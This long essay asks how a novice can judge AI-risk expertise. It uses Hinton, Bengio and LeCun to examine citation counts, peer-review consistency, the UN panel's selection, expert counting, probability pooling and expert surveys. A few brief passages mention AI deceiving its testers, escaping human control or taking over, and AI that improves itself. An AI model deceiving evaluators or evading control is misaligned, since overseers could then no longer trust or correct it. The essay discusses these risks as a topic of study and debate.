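Dag Aksnes, Liv Langfeldt and Paul Wouters reviewed several decades of research on what citations measure in *Citations, Citation Indicators, and Research Quality* (2019). They divide research quality into soundness, originality, scientific value and value to society. They conclude that citations reflect impact on, and relevance to, other scientists, with important limitations. They find no evidence that citations reflect originality, value to society or soundness, which is what a novice choosing between Hinton and LeCun wants to know about.

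A paper's citation count includes citations from people who reject its claims. In 1998 The Lancet published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and retracted it in 2010. Elizabeth Suelzer and colleagues (2019) read 1,153 works that cited the paper and classed nearly three-quarters of the citations as negative.

Interesting results can also attract citations whether or not they are true. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy's *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021) used data from three large projects in which researchers had repeated published experiments from psychology, economics, and the general journals Nature and Science. The studies that failed when repeated had more citations than those that held up, and the difference did not shrink after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations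 to the failed studies mentioned the failure.

That result comes from the social sciences, and applying it directly to the three laureates' papers would be unfair. Researchers mostly cite dropout or backpropagation because they have used it, and a method that did not work would not have collected 30,000 citations. A high count for a machine-learning method is therefore good evidence that the method is useful. Researchers who cite a forecast about machines that don't exist yet have not tested it in this way.

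In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021), Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner compared scientists' rankings by h-index with their rankings by awards in successive years. They used millions of articles and hundreds of millions of citations from two databases, covering biology, computer science, economics and physics. The match between the rankings had weakened substantially, and in physics it had disappeared by 2019.

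Koltun and Hafner connect the decline to changes in authorship. Some physics papers now have hundreds or thousands of authors, each of whom gets full credit for every citation, so someone who plays a small part in many large projects can have a huge h-index. They propose dividing a paper's citations among its authors before calculating the index, and this version matched awards better than any other measure they tried. Under that rule, each of the laureates would get about 27,000 citations from the 2015 review instead of 80,000, and Bengio would get about 13,000 of the adversarial-nets paper's 105,000 on Google Scholar.

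Comparing the h-index with prizes shows how well one marker agrees with another. Even a perfect match would mean only that both picked out Goldman's reputational experts. Researchers can score forecasts to test directly whether heavily cited people make more accurate ones.

### Inflated counts

Google Scholar's wide coverage makes its citation counts easy to manipulate. For *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2014), Emilio Delgado López-Cózar, Nicolás Robinson-García and Daniel Torres-Salinas wrote six fake papers under an invented author's name, each citing all the publications of their own research group at the University of Granada, and put them on a university website. Google Scholar indexed the fake papers. The group's 129 papers gained six citations each, 774 in all, and some members' h-indexes went up.

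People now sell citations. For *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers* (2025), Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and found signs of fraud on the platform. They then bought 50 citations from a seller for a fictional scientist. They also surveyed staff at highly ranked universities and found that many use Google Scholar to evaluate other scientists.

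The companies that run subscription databases have problems too. Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, left hundreds of academics off its 2025 list of highly cited researchers because they were named as authors on an implausible number of papers, according to Times Higher Education's *'Hyperprolific authors' omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025). The list still had 6,868 names.

Nothing suggests that Hinton, Bengio or LeCun has inflated his citation count, and buying citations would gain any of them very little. The 774 fake citations from Granada would add less than 0.1% to Bengio's million. The same number could greatly raise the count of a little-known researcher, so a novice should be much more careful with a count of 2,000 than with one of 200,000.

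Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist at Granada, told Nature that Bengio's record was "clearly outstanding" but that raw counts are "crude metrics". He did not think universities should use the rankings for marketing. Mila had already issued a press release in which its scientific director, Hugo Larochelle, said the count reflected the impact of Bengio's deep learning research. Larochelle made no claim about Bengio's views on risk.

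Yoshua Bengio says he pays "as little as possible" attention to his citation count. He told *Nature* that citations should not become an objective, because researchers would try to optimize them instead of going "after the truth". However, *Main titles and distinctions*, a biography on his website, describes him as the computer scientist with the greatest impact by citations and h-index.

### Does the gap favour the worried side?

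One argument for using citation counts as a proxy for AI risk expertise is that they may reflect breadth of knowledge. Bengio and Hinton have written more of the papers that other researchers build on than LeCun has, so they may understand a wider range of methods. One of their disagreements with him is about how fast AI will improve, and knowing more methods might help them judge that.

The difference in citations probably doesn't help much, since LeCun's knowledge of neural networks isn't in doubt either. Much of Bengio's lead over him also comes from volume, since OpenAlex lists more than two and a half times as many works by Bengio, with fewer citations per work on average. Some of the difference comes from collaborators. Hinton had co-authors on all four papers that account for most of his lead, and his students were first authors of two of them.

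The history of the ranking is a stronger reason to disregard the citation gap. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist with the most recent citations per day* (September 2018) reported that Bengio was collecting citations faster than any other computer scientist, with Hinton second and LeCun third. Hinton still thought dangerous AI was decades away, and Bengio did not begin his public warnings about extinction until 2023. A novice who judged AI risk by citations in 2018 would have trusted Bengio and Hinton when their views were much closer to LeCun's than they are now.

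Citation counts can't show whether Hinton and Bengio were right to change their minds about AI risk. People kept citing their papers in the same way afterward, because those who cited dropout or the 2015 review were rarely thinking about extinction. If LeCun announced tomorrow that he now agreed with Hinton, his citation count would not change.

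## What an employer, an official post or an accepted paper shows

An employer looks like a more current marker than an old paper or prize, because a researcher who changes his mind may also change jobs, while his citation count stays the same. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and LeCun left Meta late in 2025 to build a kind of AI that the company had stopped putting first. Journalists nearly always print an expert's employer beside the expert's name.

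An employer's name can show a novice that specialists chose this person over others, which is much like the evidence a prize gives. It can also suggest that the person has seen evidence outsiders have not, such as tests of an unreleased model. That access is closer to the position of the eyewitness in Goldman's courtroom example, where the jury can at least ask her where she was standing.

### Hinton, LeCun and Bengio at work

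In 2013, Google and Facebook each hired a neural-network pioneer. Google got Hinton by buying a small company he had started with two students. Facebook hired LeCun to launch the research laboratory that became FAIR, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). The companies wanted people who could make neural networks useful, and they chose well, but they weren't looking for someone to forecast catastrophes. The hires also don't show which man is the better judge of AI risk, because a rich company with expert staff picked each of them.

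Access to unreleased models could give one expert better evidence than another, since someone who has watched such a model deceive its testers knows something that outsiders don't. But that advantage fades with time. Anything Hinton saw inside Google is now more than three years old, and the public can use stronger systems today. Unless former colleagues confide in him, the 10% estimate he defended on the BBC in September rests on evidence that LeCun can see too. His resignation is still a good reason to think he means what he says, although at 75 he gave up less than a younger researcher would have.

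LeCun, who became Meta's chief AI scientist, had inside access for about two and a half years longer than Hinton. This supports his reassurance over Hinton's alarm less than it first appears to. According to Observer, Meta's priorities had shifted towards catching up with competitors, so the models he could see there were probably not the strongest in existence. The project he cared about was also a different kind of AI.

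That project became AMI Labs, where LeCun is executive chairman. It builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the real world behaves and predict the results of their own actions. In March 2026, investors including Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt put in $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Like a prize jury, investors choose whom to back, but they lose money if they choose badly. Still, venture investors can profit even when most of their bets fail, as long as the rare success pays enough. The investment is evidence that LeCun has some chance of being right about world models, but it is very little evidence about extinction risk.

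LeCun said at Sciences Po, a Paris university, on 16 September that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge one day, though not in the next three years, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He thinks only such an intelligence could bring the dangers that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns about. LeCun's company, AMI, hopes its systems will go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". If it succeeds, his post will give him a better view of the disputed systems than Hinton or Bengio has, and a financial reason to defend them.

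Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal, the founder of Mila and co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 to develop safer AI. Founders appoint themselves, so the title "founder" shows a novice what Bengio cares about and that others were willing to fund it. Posts at universities and non-profits don't normally give access to companies' unreleased models either. None of the three now works for a company that trains the largest language models, so a novice who wants evidence from inside one has to look elsewhere.

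Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as IBTimes Australia reports. If senior staff see information that outsiders don't, their greater concern looks like evidence that this information is alarming. But people who already worried about AI may also have joined Anthropic early and since risen to senior posts.

Jacob Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic gives some support to the second explanation. Coxon, who worked on training models at both companies, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood". The two companies build models of roughly similar strength, so if people became frightened by seeing unreleased models, staff at both should be about equally frightened. The difference he describes seems to come at least partly from whom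 each company hires and what colleagues talk about. However, this is one person's account, written just after he resigned in protest.

Insiders' testimony is more useful when they describe what they saw. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead whose 10% estimate Hinton endorsed, says that present chatbots carry a low extinction risk. He worries about AI that improves itself, which he says is "happening faster than we thought". Because this is a claim about the rate of progress, outsiders can ask Anthropic for the measurements, which they couldn't do if he had said only that insiders are scared.

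### How the UN picks an expert

Bengio holds two of the most prominent posts that governments award, as chair of the International AI Safety Report and co-chair of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Official bodies seem to give novices what they need, an authority that has already compared the experts.

The published rules for selecting the UN panel show what candidates were compared on. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the panel in August 2025 and calls for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General recommends members on the basis of "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields", an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance between regions and between men and women. No more than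 two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality.

An open call for the UN's artificial intelligence panel ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the UN. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He sent a list of 40 names to the General Assembly, which appointed them on 12 February 2026. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

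About 1.5% of applicants to the UN's AI Scientific Panel got in, a far lower rate than at any machine-learning conference, so a seat is good evidence of competence in some field. The field varies a lot, because the call listed areas from drug discovery to smart cities and online harms. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General launches call for candidates for AI Scientific Panel* lists the assessment of AI's risks and impacts as one of the "related fields". Someone could earn a seat without ever having studied whether AI might escape human control.

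The balance rules make it hard to infer anything from a researcher's absence. The United States has many leading AI scientists but can have only two members. A leading American scientist who isn't on the panel may have lost out to two other Americans, or may never have applied. The rules suit a body that has to serve every government, but they mean the panel is not a list of the world's 40 best-informed people.

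The Inquirer reported that an American delegate complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel. The complaint has some merit. The UN has published its criteria, but its public account does not explain how the reviewers scored 2,600 people against them. The resolution also doesn't require the UN to publish the members' declarations of interest. Goldman counted interests among a novice's better sources of evidence, but a novice hasn't seen these declarations, which were available to the people who chose the panel.

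On 3 March 2026 the members elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Ressa works mainly on press freedom and the integrity of information, so the members evidently did not choose the co-chairs by ranking each other on knowledge of runaway AI.

Bengio's election is in one way better evidence about his judgement than his Turing Award. ACM honoured him years before he began warning about extinction, whereas the panel's members had heard three years of warnings when they voted and still thought he could lead them. That counts against the idea that fellow experts regard him as a crank. But a chair needs to be fair, energetic and able to get 39 other people to agree on a text, and a member could think Bengio had all those qualities while finding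 his fears exaggerated. The UN also introduces him as a Turing laureate, so a novice who adds the post to the prize is partly counting the prize twice.

For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and together they had full discretion over the content. Their backing covers what the report contains, but Bengio speaks only for himself when he compares the current path of AI development to Russian roulette.

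The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also has a mandate to assess existing research without prescribing policy. According to Mila, its co-chairs described the preliminary report it published in July as a common baseline of evidence for governments. A novice who finds that the two reports agree should remember that the same man led both, though with different colleagues.

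### What peer reviewers check

An accepted paper is a more specific sign of expertise than holding a post, because reviewers have assessed particular claims in it. An editor or conference chair usually sends the paper to about three researchers in the field, who read it, score it and recommend whether to publish.

In 2014 NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, asked reviewers to comment on each paper's quality, clarity, originality and significance (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Quality covered whether the paper was technically sound and whether theory or experiments supported its claims. Reviewers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and a 3, "fairly confident", meant that they had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details. A paper could therefore be accepted even if its reviewers had not carefully checked its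 proofs.

Peer reviewers seldom repeat a paper's experiments. They keep out a lot of bad work by catching problems such as missing comparisons or conclusions that go beyond the data, but they are much less able to catch errors that aren't visible in the paper. They also can't be expected to determine whether a forecast is correct.

### Two committees, one paper

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the NeurIPS programme in 2014, tested how much acceptance depended on luck. They sent about 10% of submissions, chosen at random, to two separate committees that didn't see each other's verdicts. The organisers repeated the test with more papers in 2021, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) compared the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

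| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected share if committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021 the two committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If each had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would be expected to disagree on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). They disagreed less often than that, but their disagreement rate was closer to the random rate than to zero.

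The 23% disagreement rate understates how often the committees disagreed about accepted papers, because most of their agreement was on papers that both rejected. Acceptance is still informative, since in 2021 a paper that one committee had accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first had rejected.

The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed even less on the most prestigious selections. One picked 29 papers for a talk or "spotlight" and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

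Many of the split decisions were close calls. The organisers asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers what had happened, and in 48% of the responses the reviewers said the paper was borderline. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. In some cases one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

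Cortes and Lawrence later looked for the source of the disagreement in the 2014 scores. They treated each score as a sum of three parts:

> score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The organisers estimated how much three things contributed to the variation between scores: the paper's quality as reviewers jointly saw it (1.28), each reviewer's leniency (0.24) and each reviewer's personal opinion of the paper (1.27). They could correct for leniency, since a harsh reviewer is harsh with everyone. Shared quality then accounted for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the remaining variation. The other half came from individual reviewers' tastes or particular expertise.

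Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the scores had predicted citations. The scores did not predict citations for the 414 accepted papers, where the correlation was 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but real. One rejected paper had collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

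That conclusion may be a little harsh. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation tends to be weaker within the top of a range. Scores that fail to predict citations might still track soundness, which citation counts don't capture. Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent decisions need not be correct.

They also advise people to be wary of judging researchers by their number of papers at top conferences, especially early in a career, when one lucky or unlucky committee decision makes a large difference. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun each have hundreds of papers, so this luck has averaged out for them.

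### A laureate's name on the manuscript

The 2021 NeurIPS reviewers did not see who had written the papers, but many journals do show reviewers the names. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested what difference this makes, using a finance paper by two members of the team. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, had about 54,000 Google Scholar citations. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so the institution was the same whichever name the reviewers saw.

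A finance journal's editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. For the main comparison, the invitation named no author. Reviewers then received a manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua, or no author. The team had kept the paper offline so nobody could look up who wrote it.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor changes |
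| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Vernon Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Every reviewer in the table read the same paper, but those who saw Smith's name rated it more favourably. One could defend this because a Nobel laureate's finance paper is probably better than average. That defence is weaker for their higher ratings of whether the data supported the conclusions, since they could check this in the paper itself.

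The study used one paper, one journal and one very famous author, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts attributed to more or less prestigious universities and countries, and found only weak signs of bias. But *The present and future of peer review* reports that reviewers at a computing conference who could see names and affiliations were more likely to favour famous authors, top universities and top companies. An author's fame probably influences reviewers more than the prestige of their institution does.

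For a novice, publication is weaker evidence of a paper's quality when the author is a laureate than when the author is unknown, because the prize may have helped persuade the reviewers. This would be another example of the Matthew effect.

### Where each side makes its case

Hinton and Bengio published their warning about AI in 2024 in Science, one of the world's leading journals. The article appeared in the Policy Forum section, which carries arguments about policy rather than new experiments. Reviewers of such an article can check that it represents the research fairly and that its reasoning holds together, but not whether a system that nobody has built will escape control. Sceptics and believers alike should therefore take its publication in Science as a sign that the argument is respectable, and not much more.

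Most of the case for catastrophic risk has appeared outside accepted papers. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are books. Hinton gave his 10% estimate in a television interview. Bengio has made his case in a TED talk and before a Canadian parliamentary committee, and Coxon and Hubinger made theirs in posts on X.

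LeCun relies on the same kinds of outlet. He argues in podcasts, public debates and LinkedIn threads, according to Agenda Digitale's *AMI Labs*. This autumn he has added a magazine interview, the Sciences Po lecture and a press event in Seoul. He has no equivalent of the *Science* article.

The same seems true of the sceptics in general. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, say that there are "hardly any scholarly publications" that rigorously and systematically oppose the risk case. They name one exception, a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, and find the rest of the criticism in blogs, opinion pieces and social media. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, so a sceptic might doubt his neutrality. However, the paper's stated aim is to put the critics' arguments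 into a form that scholars can assess.

One of those arguments is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, such as bias and misinformation. Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of the industry, and an editorial in Nature have both made similar arguments. The argument could be correct even if the risk of extinction were 10%, because it is about where attention should go. Some of the missing scholarship, if written, would therefore not help a novice choose between Hinton and LeCun.

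The obvious explanation for the gap is that the case against catastrophic risk fails when someone tries to write it out carefully. If so, the gap is evidence for Hinton's view.

People tend to write papers about things that worry them. LeCun calls an AI takeover science fiction, and a busy scientist who thinks that has little reason to spend a year refuting it. People who are worried about it think it is the most important subject there is, and would write about it at length whether or not they were right.

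Journals and funders may also influence which views on AI risk get published. Editors and reviewers at top journals have incentives to favour fashionable topics and funders' priorities, according to *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble*, a general account of science that doesn't discuss AI risk. *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers, social bias* notes that critics have long complained that peer review disfavours studies that challenge conventional wisdom. It isn't obvious whether that has held back warnings about extinction more than replies to them, but it may well have, because extinction was a fringe subject in computer science for years.

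Evidence for the sceptical view may also appear in papers whose titles don't mention existential risk. A study showing that language models fail at long-range planning supports LeCun's position without mentioning extinction, and so does technical work on world models. Anyone who searches for papers against existential risk will miss both.

A shortage of sceptical papers is only weak evidence that the risk case is sound. Suppose the chance of finding hardly any such papers is 90% if the case is sound and 60% if it is unsound, because most sceptics would not bother to write. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a novice's confidence in the risk case from 50% to 60%. These percentages are guesses, and the ratio would be closer to 1 if sceptics almost never bother to write.

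The shortage has also become harder to interpret because of a change at arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post preprints. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). According to The Decoder, moderators had been struggling with a large number of such papers, many of them written with AI. arXiv never officially accepted position papers, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers, including those on AI's effects on society, are exempt.

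Many arguments about catastrophic risk, on both sides, are position papers. One posted in arXiv's computer science section before the change had usually received only a brief check by a moderator, while a newer one should have been peer reviewed, so a novice needs to check the date. The change affects newcomers to the debate more than an established camp, because the warnings already posted can stay. A sceptic who now writes the systematic reply that Swoboda and colleagues could hardly find must get it through peer review before posting it there, and if NeurIPS is any guide, a paper that one committee would accept has about an even chance of being accepted by another.

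## Counting decorated experts on each side

In late 2023 Hinton wrote on X that because LeCun thought the risk of AI taking over was minuscule, he must be giving minuscule weight to the opinions of "many other equally qualified experts". LeCun replied that those experts' assumptions were wrong.

Hinton and LeCun already disagreed about the motives behind warnings of AI risk. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), the computer scientist Andrew Ng had claimed that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to win laws that would hurt open-source rivals. Hinton replied that this theory did not fit his decision to leave Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. LeCun sided with Ng and told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to lock up AI research. He was milder about motives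 than Ng, however. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* quotes him saying that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but mistaken, because they believed that superhuman AI was imminent and would have all the characteristics of current language models. He probably rejects the same assumptions in Hinton's case.

A simple calculation shows the force of Hinton's complaint. Suppose LeCun would put the risk at zero if he had heard no one else's opinion, the other experts put it at 10%, and his final estimate is a weighted average of the two. To reach 0.1%, he must give the others a weight of 1% (0.01 × 10% = 0.1%). If he regarded even one of them as his equal and gave that person half the weight, he would reach 5%.

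Philosophers call this problem peer disagreement. Adam Elga argued in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. David Christensen added in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) that your reason for discounting a peer should not depend on the reasoning you disagree about. This counts against LeCun's reply that Hinton is wrong about how AI will develop, because that is what they disagree about.

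LeCun could reasonably answer, though, that if experts always deferred to the average of their peers, none could ever be right when the majority was wrong. Hinton himself spent years giving very little weight to the many qualified people who had written off neural networks, and he turned out to be right.

None of this is much use to a novice, who can't tell whether LeCun's objection to the assumptions is good but can still count the experts on each side.

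### Two against one

Suppose the question is simply whether AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. A novice starts at even odds, and each of the three laureates has a 60% chance of answering correctly. A "yes" from any of them is then 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the risk is serious as if it isn't, so it multiplies the novice's odds by 1.5. A "no" divides them by 1.5. If all three judge independently, the odds are:

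> 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.5

When equally reliable experts judge a question independently, a one-vote majority leaves a novice who began at even odds exactly as confident as a single expert is reliable. If each expert is right 60% of the time, a two-to-one split gives the majority view odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. If laureates are right about this kind of question only 52% of the time, the same split gives a probability of 52%.

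Suppose Hinton and Bengio share one source of opinion, for example because Bengio adopted Hinton's view without examining it. Their two warnings then carry no more information than one, so the odds are 1 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1 and the novice is back at 50%.

Bengio's judgment probably depended partly on Hinton's. Suppose Bengio was equally likely to have adopted Hinton's verdict or judged for himself. If the risk is serious, the probability that both men warn is 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48. If it isn't, the probability is 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.28. Their joint warning multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by about 1.7, and LeCun's denial divides the result by 1.5, which leaves the novice with a probability of 53%.

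Hinton and Bengio may not have formed their views on AI risk independently. They have worked in the same circle for decades, and they went public with their concerns within weeks of each other in the spring of 2023, when Bengio backed a call for a pause in AI development and Hinton left Google. But each also seems to have thought the issue through himself. Bengio wrote that his "apprehension steadily grew" as ChatGPT and similar systems improved, while Hinton emphasized that digital copies of a network can pool what they learn.

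Both men were reacting to the same handful of language models, so they could catch each other's misreadings of that evidence, but neither would notice if the evidence itself was misleading. LeCun saw the same models and came out of the same circle, having worked in Hinton's Toronto group in the late 1980s, so a difference in training doesn't explain why he disagrees. Ng isn't a fully independent vote on LeCun's side either, since the two have argued the same case about open-source AI.

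Counting experts gets less plausible as the numbers grow. If 300 scientists warn about AI, 100 disagree and each judges independently with 60% reliability, the odds in favour of the warning are 1.5 to the power of 200, or about 10 to the power of 35. A head count can't justify that much confidence about the future of AI. People in a field read the same papers, use the same systems and talk to each other, so their judgements are not independent, and after the first few independent opinions the rest add little.

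A single famous expert can still shift people's views a lot. The LessWrong post *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* mentions a friend who was unconvinced by the arguments for AI risk until he heard Hinton in May 2023. Hinton's standing gave him good reason to stop dismissing those arguments, but not to side with Hinton against LeCun.

### Averaging the estimates

Counting votes treats a 10% estimate and a 90% estimate as the same "yes". A novice could instead combine the experts' probabilities, but the result depends heavily on the method.

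Take illustrative estimates of 10% for Hinton and 0.1% for LeCun. The plain average is 5.05%. A common alternative converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the square root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds:

> pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

Hinton's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. LeCun's 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, or 0.001. The square root of their product is about 0.0105, a probability of about 1%. Averaging the two percentages directly gives about 5%, so the same two opinions can produce a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 20.

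| Estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% and 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 10% and one in a million | 5.00% | 0.03% |
| 50% and 0.1% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 10%, 10% and 0.1% | 6.7% | 2.3% |

The plain average suits someone who thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. The geometric mean gives more consistent results when new evidence arrives. If something happens that both experts agree should triple the odds of catastrophe, a novice who uses the geometric mean gets the same answer whether he pools their estimates before or after they update. With the plain average, he gets 13.8% if he pools before the update and 12.6% if he pools after it.

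For this dispute, the plain average seems safer. The geometric mean gives enormous influence to whoever gives the lowest estimate, as the second row of the table shows. If LeCun said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the pooled risk would fall by a factor of about 30, and if he said zero, it would be zero whatever the other estimates were. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance of something that has never happened, so the pooled risk shouldn't depend on that difference.

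The choice of method also affects Hinton's complaint. If LeCun privately put the risk at one in a million, gave Hinton's 10% equal weight and pooled the two by the geometric mean, he would get about 1 in 3,000. That is still minuscule, even though he would have treated Hinton as a full equal.

*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Hinton's independent personal assessment is above 50%. Hinton has explained that he usually gives 10% to 20% because he takes account of people he knows who think the risk is lower. He accuses LeCun of not adjusting for his peers' views in this way. A novice who averages Hinton's public figure with LeCun's therefore counts the sceptics twice. Using 50% instead gives an average of 25%, but the novice would then be relying on a personal assessment that Hinton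 doesn't put forward as his best estimate.

### Surveys that pick experts by their credentials

Three laureates are a tiny sample and may be an unrepresentative one. LeCun claimed in May 2023 that "almost everyone" thought making superhuman AI safe was "eminently doable". Researchers have tried to find out what a wider group thinks by using credentials to choose whom to ask.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to people at two conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in AI according to a Microsoft database. They asked how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be if machines reached human level. On average, the most-cited authors put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 8%. People at a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning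 AI able to do most things humans can, put it at 24%.

These answers don't show that the best scientists are the least worried. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied, and the people at the other conference attended because they were interested in human-level AI. Members of the Greek association, who had no such citation record as a group, gave 6%. The answers also predate most of the systems that changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds.

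The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has run four rounds since 2016 and picks people by where they have published. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted everyone they could find who had published in 2022 in any of six leading conferences and journals, including NeurIPS. About 18,500 invitations arrived, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

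The team asked about extinction in several ways. The median answer to the question closest to Müller and Bostrom's was a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and the mean was 9%. The median answer to a question about AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was also 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. The medians are lower because a minority gave very high figures, which raise the mean but have little effect on the median.

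These results don't fit LeCun's "almost everyone". Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Grace and colleagues also described Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may do exactly what you ask rather than what you want, and 57% thought this problem was harder than other problems in AI. Other answers were more favorable to LeCun, as 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% thought concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

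Whether the most decorated respondents thought differently is the question that bears on credentials. The share of each group who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5% was:

| Respondents | Gave at least 5% |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Began a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 10 or more years in their field | 51.4% |
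| 20 or more years in their field | 48.0% |

Citations made almost no difference. The odds that someone with 10,000 citations gave at least 5% were 0.94 times the odds for respondents in general, a likelihood ratio too close to 1 to be useful. Citation count also made no significant difference to when people expected human-level AI. Researchers with 20 years in their field were somewhat less worried, which might reflect experience or habits formed when AI was far weaker.

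These figures are rough because the groups are small. Grace and colleagues looked up public data such as citations for a random sample of 369 respondents, and few of them can have had 10,000 citations. All three laureates would fall into that top citation group and into the group with 20 years in their field, so a novice who knew only that could not guess which of them was worried.

How much people had thought about the subject seemed to matter more than their citations. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Thinking about a problem may improve your estimate, but people who already find it frightening will also spend more time thinking about it. Severin Field's survey of AI experts is a more direct test because it looks at what people know about safety research.

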